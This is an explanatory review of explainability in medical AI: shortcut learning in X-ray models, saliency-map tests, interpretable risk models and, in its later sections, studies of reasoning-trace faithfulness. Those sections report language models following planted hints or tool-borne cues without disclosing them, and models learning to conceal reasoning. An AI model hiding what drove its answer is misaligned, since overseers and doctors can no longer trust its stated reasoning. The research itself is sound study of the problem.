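Finally, they edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four raised the output more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative X-ray, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the output sharply. These results each come from a single example, but together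 with the accuracy figures they are strong evidence that the models used the markers and the patient's position.

The team used the heatmaps to decide where to make the edits. The heatmaps alone could not establish that the diaphragm, for instance, was a shortcut rather than a sign of disease, or show how much each model's accuracy depended on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues doubted even the 0.76, because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and either might correlate with infection. The team concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

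Some shortcuts affect the whole image, so a heatmap can't locate them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detector models that each test for one property of an image. They could distinguish positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, by sharpness and contrast. If the positive X-rays are slightly blurrier all over, a classifier can use the blur in the lungs, and the heatmap will look reasonable because it highlights the lungs.

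### Heatmaps of randomised networks

DeGrave and colleagues also checked that their heatmaps were related to the models. On 100 X-rays, replacing the 10% of pixels with the highest scores shifted the models' output significantly more than replacing random pixels. The randomisation test had suggested two years earlier that some methods might fail such a check.

In that test, Adebayo and colleagues took networks trained on photographs, items of clothing and handwritten digits, and randomised their weights one block at a time, starting at the output end. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the network lost what it had learned. Those from Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, showed no change however many blocks were randomised. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomised. The signs of the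 pixel scores no longer matched the originals, but a viewer could easily have missed this.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels before training. The networks memorised over 95% of the meaningless labels but could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, and its pictures closely resembled those of a simple edge detector. On a chest X-ray, crisp outlines of the ribs and heart could make it look as if a network had examined the image carefully, even if it had learned nothing about medicine.

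*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a heatmap will almost always highlight it, whatever the network has learned. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but passing the test still proves little. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a minimum that even the most naive method should meet. Researchers still use it, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image network.

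### Comparison with radiologists' outlines

A heatmap can depend on the network and still fail to show where the disease is. Researchers at Stanford compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten types of finding, and their outlines served as the correct answers. Three other radiologists marked the same findings as a human benchmark.

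The researchers measured overlap and hit rate. Overlap was the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they covered, so 1 is a perfect match. The hit rate was how often the hottest point of the heatmap fell inside the correct outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its overlap was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower.

The gap was largest for lung lesions, a category that includes nodules and masses. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 66% lower. Grad-CAM also did badly on support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The model was excellent at recognising when an X-ray contained a device, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's hottest point was on the device only 36% of the time.

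Small findings are hard to locate partly because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. The Stanford heatmaps had 14 × 14 cells, which the software stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. If the X-ray covers 40 centimetres, each cell is almost 3 centimetres across, and many lung nodules would fit inside one. Overlap was also lower for long, thin or irregular findings, and the heatmaps often merged separate patches into one.

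It is less clear what a good heatmap would look like for diffuse findings. If haze covers both lungs, changing any one part may barely affect the score, because the rest is still there. The heatmap may then show only the part the model is most sensitive to. Yet Grad-CAM had higher overlap than the radiologists on two findings that can be hazy, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). On consolidation its overlap was more than twice theirs, so theirs must have been below 0.45. Experts therefore often disagree about where such a finding ends. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

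A heatmap explains the score for one disease the model has learned to detect, so a pneumonia model can't flag an unexpected broken rib. Overlap also tended to be lower when the model was less confident, which is likely with diseases that were rare in its training data. Rare findings are also hard to study. The Stanford team left out fractures because the test set contained fewer than ten.

A poor match doesn't show whether the heatmap or the model is at fault. If the red patch is far from the tumour, the heatmap may be misrepresenting a good model, or it may be correctly showing that the model used something else. DeGrave and colleagues favoured the second explanation for earlier failures of this kind. The Stanford researchers thought it difficult, if not impossible, to distinguish the two from the match alone, and advised against using heatmaps to judge whether a model uses the right part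 of the image.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to look for shortcuts because their models had done badly on outside data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help someone who had no such warning.

They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted shortcuts in some of the training data. The shortcuts were a striped pattern, a blurred background, and a hospital tag reading "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a model relied on a shortcut, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as reliant if more than 85% of these images moved to the class linked with the shortcut, and as normal if fewer than 10%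 moved for every shortcut and class.

They then compared the heatmaps of reliant and normal models, using plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps of reliant models could reveal it, but they were less effective with the blur. When the image had no tag, the heatmaps did not reliably distinguish a reliant model from a normal one, so an engineer who inspected only untagged X-rays would probably miss the problem. The heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a shortcut that the model did not use, much as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks.

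The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw one of two other types of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. No explanation helped participants detect a shortcut if they had not been told about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps did not help even those who had been told. The only effective method measures how much a model depends on a concept named by the user, and it worked only for visible shortcuts.

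A study of dog breeds supports few conclusions about radiologists, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. But the dog-breed result fits the COVID-19 case, where the markers were visible, confined to one spot and present on many X-rays, and the team already knew that something was wrong.

### Why the right place is not enough

Suppose a model reports a collapsed lung and the heatmap is red over the upper left chest, where the lung has collapsed. The model may have detected the thin line at the lung's edge, or it may have detected the drain that doctors had already inserted to treat the collapse. The two can be so close together that a coarse heatmap would look the same either way. A model that relies on drains would score well on past X-rays but miss the untreated patients who most need it.

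A heatmap shows where on an X-ray a model focused, but the reader has to infer what the model detected there. *LungCraft*, which describes a lung cancer model, makes such an inference when it takes heatmaps centred on tumours as confirmation that the model's attention corresponds to clinical reasoning. The heatmaps are consistent with that, but also with a model that responds to any bright object of about the right size.

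A heatmap's imprecision is easier to miss when software turns the heatmap into words. *IHRAS* describes a system that writes chest X-ray reports. A classifier identifies the disease, Grad-CAM highlights a region, a second network names the anatomical structure in that region, and a language model writes the report. The second network outlines structures well, with an average overlap of 87%, but this does not show that Grad-CAM highlighted the right one. A radiologist can see on the heatmap that a red patch is blurred and spills over the heart, but cannot tell this from the words "left lung" in a report.

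Vision-language models can write a report directly from an image and may not need a heatmap. When such a model gives a location as the reason for its diagnosis, this self-explanation needs its own test of whether that part of the image affected the answer.

### Locating findings and catching gross errors

Many radiologists may not care what the model based its output on, as long as the heatmap points them to something they can judge for themselves. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the lesion in 91% of 912 CT images, and the heatmaps' average overlap with radiologists' outlines was 0.72. The few lesions Grad-CAM missed or showed too faintly were typically smaller than 3 millimetres or had low contrast. Three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with the heatmaps, but they had already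 read every scan once without them, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. How doctors respond when the model is wrong is a separate question.

Heatmaps can also expose gross errors. In *Medical image classification by incorporating clinical variables and learned features*, the heatmaps of two comparison models were scattered and often fell outside the chest. Errors like these are visible without a radiologist's outline and are reason enough to investigate a model. For *PulmoX-Net*, another chest X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps of correct predictions. They judged that 95 matched the expected region at least partly, but nine showed the model focusing on artefacts, such as marks unrelated to the patient's anatomy, even though any test of accuracy would have counted those predictions as successes.

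A suspicious heatmap is therefore a better reason to start investigating a model than a reassuring one is to stop. Because the heatmap may be a false alarm, the next step is to edit the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, and see whether the model's output changes. Developers can also look for shortcuts and other problems in the data before training a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that checks large collections of X-rays and selects some for manual review.

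## A pneumonia risk model that can be read directly

DeGrave and colleagues had to edit X-rays to confirm what their classifiers had learned. A doctor can sometimes find a fault in an interpretable model just by reading it. The best-known case began in the mid-1990s, when a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and often safer.

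*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models built to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death. The most accurate were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a traditional method that adds up weighted inputs. Another method produced if-then rules that people could read, including one that said asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used the pattern to decide whom to admit might send asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

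The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but worried about similar faults that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy.

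### How an additive model works

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 inputs for each. A model of this type has one curve per input and adds up the values it reads off the curves:

score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + f46(x46)

The starting score b is the same for everyone, and f1 is the curve for the first input. The curves can bend, unlike in logistic regression, where each must be a straight line. The software builds them in small steps, adjusting them where the predictions are still wrong. Caruana and colleagues did this on 100 random resamplings of the patients and used the variation between the results to draw error bars on each curve.

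To find a patient's risk of death, a doctor looks up the patient's value on each curve and adds the scores. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 means a 50% risk, and a total of −2.2 means about 10%, which is close to the average in these records. Here is an example with invented numbers and only four inputs.

| Input | Patient's value | Score |
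|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | −2.2 |
| Age | 82 | +0.2 |
| Breaths per minute | 40 | +0.6 |
| Temperature | 37.5 °C | −0.1 |
| Asthma | yes | −0.3 |
| **Total** | | **−1.8** |

A total of −1.8 corresponds to a risk of 14%. If the hospital admits patients with a risk above 15%, this woman goes home.

A model that only adds up separate curves can't represent how one input's effect depends on another. Caruana and colleagues therefore added ten terms for pairs of inputs, each of which a doctor can view as a coloured grid. One grid showed that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients.

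### Correcting the asthma score

The new model had learned the same pattern as the old one, and its graph for asthma showed a negative score. "Your asthma lowered your predicted risk" would have accurately described how the model reached its prediction, but it would not have been medically sound. Doctors noticed the fault because they found it implausible that asthma would lower a patient's risk.

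Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to correct the model. Setting the asthma score to zero would raise the woman's total to −1.5 and her risk to 18%, so the hospital would admit her. An expert could instead redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. With a score of +0.3, her risk would be 23%. Nobody can tell from the records which number is right, because they contain little evidence of how asthmatic patients would have done with ordinary care.

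Editing the asthma graph might work better than deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model, because it leaves the other curves unchanged. With retraining, other inputs that are common in asthmatic patients, such as wheezing, could take over part of asthma's effect.

The graphs also revealed problems that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

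SHAP scores for the neural networks might also have revealed the asthma pattern, since asthma is a single yes-or-no input that doctors understand. But no one could have used them to remove the pattern from the networks by changing one number.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for interpretable models partly on the grounds that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it always matched what the model computes, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original model. If it matches only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

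An explanation that predicts a model's output correctly may still give the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race and could have produced the same result.

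Her argument holds against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but it is weaker against an explanation of one decision, as an example in her own appendix shows. A bank's model might contain hundreds of rules, each enough to refuse a loan. The bank can show one rule that the applicant met, which is a true and sufficient reason for the refusal but does not replace the model. An opaque model has no such rule to look up, but the bank can run it again with a higher income and truthfully report that the decision would have changed. An explanation can therefore be completely faithful about one narrow question. The applicant still has to trust that someone checked the explanation and chose a useful question.

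Rudin also points out that complicated models make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If staff get 1% of these entries wrong, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their file.

### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less interpretable to be more accurate, especially for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so she expects at least one of them to be readable. But many people accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate, and an article on the OECD's AI policy website, *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, presents a trade-off between performance and interpretability as a fact.

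One of Rudin's examples is a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that the interpretable and opaque models performed equally well.

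Medical studies since then mostly support her. In the largest, *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026) used 387,407 emergency visits to predict which patients doctors would admit. They used the earlier patients to train an additive model with ten pairs of inputs and the later ones to test it. Two smaller studies, *Predicting mental health risk in adolescents using interpretable machine learning* and *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, used logistic regression as the interpretable model. The opaque model in every row below is a set of boosted trees, in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

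| Prediction | Interpretable model | AUC | AUC of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | Additive, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Hospital readmission within 30 days | Additive, with pairs | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Admission from the emergency department | Additive, with pairs | 0.817 | 0.821 |
| Mental health risk in adolescents | Logistic regression | 0.805 | 0.806 |
| Recovery after surgery for bleeding around the brain | Logistic regression | 0.881 | 0.885 |

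The first two rows come from Caruana and colleagues. The difference of 0.004 in the third row is statistically significant but small. Out of 1,000 pairs, each with one admitted and one discharged patient, the additive model would rank about four fewer correctly. The surgery study had only 78 patients, and its researchers warn that it could not have distinguished the methods even if they differed. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* also found no significant difference between boosted trees and logistic regression, but its confidence interval included an advantage of up to 0.04 for the trees.

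Interpretable models differ in accuracy and in how easy they are to read. In the emergency study, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.742, about 0.075 lower than the additive model. The additive model is harder to read because it includes curves and pairwise interactions.

The evidence from credit is less favourable. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues, in which combinations of many models consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026) reports a much larger gap for company defaults: boosted trees had a balanced accuracy of 0.901, compared with 0.551 for logistic regression, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But only 1.4% of the companies defaulted. With the usual cut-off of 50%, logistic regression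 would probably have classified almost no companies as risky, so a lower cut-off might have closed much of the gap. The study did not test an additive model.

Boosted trees may also no longer be the best opaque models, because neural networks pretrained on many tables of data now compete with them. *TabAbax* (2026) compared 99 methods on 51 datasets, and one of these networks, Kumo-Tabular, had a win rate of about 95%. Studies that compare interpretable models only with boosted trees may therefore underestimate how much less accurate an interpretable model is than the best opaque one.

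Some researchers choose an opaque model even when the gain is small. *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* reports that a form of regression that drops unhelpful inputs performed comparably to boosted trees. The researchers chose the trees, partly because they handle missing values and partly because SHAP could explain their predictions.

### When a readable model is hard to understand

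The additive model for hospital readmission has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than trying to examine them all. They say that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, but even 100 is far more than a doctor can keep in mind. Anyone can check the model's arithmetic, but a dangerous term could easily go unnoticed among thousands.

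A single term can be hard to understand too. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the grids for pairs of inputs are often too irregular for anyone to compare with medical knowledge. His model uses only a few grids and restricts each to one smooth hill or valley. He reports that this model matches ordinary additive models in accuracy and approaches those with unrestricted pairs.

Correlated inputs, which were a problem for Shapley values, also make the curves ambiguous. Suppose that two blood tests for kidney function always rise and fall together, and that a bad result on both should add 1 to the risk score. The model can add 1 for the first test and 0 for the second, or 3 for the first and −2 for the second. The predictions are identical, but in the second version a bad result on the second test appears to protect the patient. Statisticians call this problem concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm*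 (2023) proposes penalizing correlated curves during training, which makes the curves more stable but can reduce accuracy.

A clear curve can also be wrong. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They add that either jump could come from other variables or from chance patterns in the data. The asthma score attracted attention because it contradicted what doctors knew, so a false pattern with a plausible explanation is more likely to stay in the model.

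### Images and language

A model that uses one curve per input is poorly suited to X-rays, because the brightness of a single pixel is uninformative without the pixels around it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the answer depends mainly on combinations of many inputs.

Rudin's alternative for images is a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head to one stored example and the throat to another, then add up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. The comparisons are part of the calculation, so the explanation is not post-hoc. But the network has also learned what counts as similar, so a radiologist who sees a match between two patches of lung still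 has to guess whether it is based on texture, brightness or something else.

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. But they acknowledge that no language model is yet known to be interpretable by design, although some researchers are trying to build models that are easier to read.

### Validation instead of explanation

Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody fully understands how it works, because trials have shown that it helps. Some people think medical AI should meet the same standard. In *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt, an ethics intern at Santa Clara University, reports that some authors prefer a rigorously tested opaque model to a less tested interpretable one. He would put validation first and interpretability second, and would never use post-hoc explanations to justify individual predictions to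 patients.

His best example is a model from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A 2021 investigation found that it performed worse than the company had claimed and produced so many false alarms that staff grew tired of them. Explaining the model would not have been a way to measure either problem. But the model also relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a sepsis test. Hackstadt argues that the model's opacity hid this circular logic. An additive model with the test order as an input would have made it easier to see.

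Testing on new patients can also reveal a drop in performance that nobody could see in a curve. The most accurate heart disease model in the study above had an AUC of 0.952 on past records but 0.888 on patients the researchers followed afterwards. That drop is much larger than any gap between interpretable and opaque models in the table.

Caruana (2017) replied to the validation view in a lecture. He imagined a model trained on a million patients, with thousands of excellent inputs and an AUC of 0.95 on test data, and said it would still not be safe until an expert could understand and edit it. In the asthma case, for example, the test records come from hospitals that gave asthmatic patients intensive care. A model that treats asthma as protective therefore scores better on those records, and correcting it would probably lower its measured accuracy. A study that follows new patients has the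 same problem if their doctors continue to treat asthma aggressively. A trial in which the model decides who is admitted could expose the fault, but only by endangering asthmatic patients, and the average result might still look good if they were a small share of the participants.

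## Reasoning traces that leave out the hint behind the answer

A language model can write out a reasoning trace before it answers. A doctor reading the trace can spot a wrong fact about her patient, but she can't tell from the text whether the model's answer was influenced by something the trace never mentions, such as a remark in the referral letter. Researchers test for this by planting such a remark themselves.

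### The hint experiment

The experiment has four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the case only if the model's answer switches to C.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

The result is the share of kept cases whose trace mentions the hint. An example with two models and invented counts shows why the third step matters.

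| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a hint | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Traces that mention the hint | 460 | 110 |
| Answers that switch to the hint | 240 | 40 |
| Switched answers whose trace mentions the hint | 60 | 10 |
| **Acknowledgement rate** | **25%** | **25%** |
| Switched answers whose trace omits the hint | 180 | 30 |

When the hint changed the answer, both models' traces mention it a quarter of the time, which is their acknowledgement rate. Over all 1,000 questions, A's traces mention the hint 46% of the time and B's only 11%, but 400 of A's mentions come from questions where the hint did not change its answer. The acknowledgement rate doesn't show how many times each model followed the hint without mentioning it. A did so 180 times and B only 30, so a hospital would be safer with B.

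Some switches also happen by chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Suppose each question has four options, and A switched 60 times to one of the two options that were neither its first answer nor the hinted one. Then about 30 of its 240 switches to the hinted option probably happened by chance too, so there was no influence to report in those traces. Excluding them would raise A's rate to 60 out of 210, or 29%.

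### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the experiment in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their traces, the models justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

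In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download. Its 498 exam questions produced 10,276 switched answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference, since two models that both have 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

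This is not good evidence of progress since 2025, because Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8% where Chen and colleagues had got 39%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the company serving the model may have updated it, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Barez and colleagues cite a third study that found 59%. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which 94.6% of harmful hints, but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, appeared in the same model's traces. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little without details of the hints and the judge used to measure it.

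Young's results by type of hint show how much the judge matters. He also scored every trace by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sending the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Content of the hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
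| Data tags around the question list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from the Sonnet column that traces are least likely to acknowledge social pressure, but in the phrase-search column the professor's opinion is the hint acknowledged most often. The results probably differ because Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, while the phrase search accepted any mention. A trace might mention the professor's opinion, set it aside and then argue for C on apparently independent grounds. That trace is more useful to a doctor than one that leaves out the opinion, because she at least learns that it was there, but it would mislead her about how much it influenced the answer.

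People who see only the final answer are less likely to learn about the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompts asked the models to select one option, so brevity may explain part of the gap.

### Hints that arrive through a tool

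In most of these experiments, the hint is in the user's own message. A medical assistant built on a language model would also use tools to fetch records, letters and emails, any of which could sway it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the source matters. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave 15 models a cue to what the user would like to hear. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

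Gema and colleagues counted a trace only if it recorded a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference; a mention alone did not count. For all 15 models, traces recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Traces also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. In a separate test of whether models could read the cues, all 11 models tested identified the right preference more than 80% of the time, so misunderstanding the cues is not the main explanation.

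The team also measured how often an answer follows a cue without the trace recording it:

silent following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

For model A in the invented example, this is 0.24 × 0.75 = 0.18. By this measure, the OLMo models do fairly well with tools despite their poor traces, because they seldom followed cues from tools. Across the 15 models, silent following was 3 to 21 points more common when the cue came from a tool.

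Instructing the models to name the source of everything they used narrowed the gap between tools and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often followed hints in user messages without mentioning them. Telling the models that someone would review their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects.

These cues concerned politics, ethics and expertise, and a model may have good reason to adapt to a user's expertise. It would be more worrying if a triage system adapted to a note about the patient's insurance without mentioning it in its reasoning, but we can't infer how often that would happen from a test involving a vote about refugees.

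### Four conditions of a faithful trace

A hint experiment detects one kind of failure. Barez and colleagues set out four conditions that a trace should meet. In their example, a model correctly calculates the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres as 30 centimetres.

**Causal relevance** means that each step affects the answer. If someone replaces a step with its opposite and the model still answers 30, that step had no effect.

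**Causal dependence** means that the answer comes from the reasoning as a whole. Suppose the prompt falsely states that the sides add up to 32, and the model copies that number into its last step without mentioning the source. The earlier steps are correct geometry, but they did not produce the 32.

A trace is **complete** if it discloses every critical cause of the answer. It doesn't have to describe every internal operation, but it can't leave out the false statement.

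**Soundness** means that the steps follow the proper standards of the field, such as logic or the law. Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it is required. They say it is not strictly necessary, because a model's actual reasoning can be flawed, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. A trace that truthfully recorded a wrong calculation would be faithful in the usual sense but would fail the soundness condition.

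A careful reader can spot some failures. In one example, a trace gives the triangle's longest side as 16 but later, without comment, uses 13 when adding up the sides. The answer is right, but the written steps don't lead to it. When a trace omits a hint, there is no such contradiction for the reader to notice.

### Why the text and the computation differ

Barez and colleagues offer several explanations for these omissions but caution that much of the evidence comes from small models. A language model computes many things in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of text. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may retrieve the memorised answer, use the eight times table and carry out the division all at once. The trace describes only one of these routes, usually the one closest to a textbook explanation.

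One route can also replace another. Deleting the step "12 × 12 = 144" from a trace about the square root of 144 may not change the answer, because the model can get to 12 another way. The step then fails the test of causal relevance even if the model used it. Evidence from inside the network can help show how the model reached its answer, and in one case it showed that a model had worked backwards from a hint to invent its steps.

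Training could in principle make a model's written reasoning match the computation behind its answer more closely. Researchers who penalised inconsistent explanations had only partial success, and on complex problems the models often went back to giving plausible steps that had not caused the answer. Other findings suggest that models can learn to conceal reasoning their developers would object to.

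### How many researchers rely on traces

Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 papers on reasoning traces, dated April 2024 to June 2025, to count how often researchers depend on traces being faithful. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a claim about safety would fail if the traces were unfaithful, for example because the researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading them. This share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37); in law and finance it was 3 of 13. Another 15.2% of all the papers presented traces to people as explanations without building anything on them.

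GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts of at most 12,000 characters, and the team added manual checks for the high-stakes fields. With only 35 papers, the true share in medicine could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to over half. The figure also describes what researchers wrote, and hospitals may be more or less careful.

### Objections to the hint test

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes the fullest case that a trace can omit the hint and still be faithful. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that had failed the hint test and ran two other tests on them. In the first, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and asked for the answer again. This changed the answer for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for as many as 60% with one small Llama model. In the second, they retrained the model to forget a single step, and counted the trace as faithful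 if forgetting any one step changed the answer. At least half of the small Llama model's traces passed this test for every type of hint.

A trace can pass both tests and still be incomplete, because they only measure whether the text affects the answer. Suppose a hint towards pneumonia leads a model to write that the patient's cough and fever suggest pneumonia, and the model then answers "pneumonia" because of that sentence. The trace would pass both tests. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints can influence answers this way, through traces that never mention them. The doctor can usefully check the cough and fever, but she doesn't know that the model might have written something else without the hint.

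They also tested whether traces leave out hints only because they are brief. If so, a model that writes many traces for the same question should mention the hint in some of them. With a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. With hints in data tags or visual marks, writing more traces hardly raised the chance. Even the 90% figure is consistent with a low rate per trace, which matters because a patient's doctor normally gets only one. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87^16, or 89%.

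Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount is dangerous. Their argument is most convincing when someone wants to contest a decision.

A broader objection is that nobody knows which test to believe. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, Gemma did relatively well when they replaced the trace and badly when they removed steps, while a Llama model showed the opposite pattern. Altering traces also has the same weakness as altering inputs, since the answer may change only because the text is odd.

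Researchers lack traces that they know to be faithful or unfaithful, so Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label over 1,000 traces. The experts agreed well, though they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. They judged 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers to be unfaithful. But they had to rely on visible signs such as skipped steps, so a detection method that matches their labels may only detect what looks unfaithful to an expert. Both the experts and the method could miss an omitted hint if the trace reads smoothly.

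### Problems that need written steps

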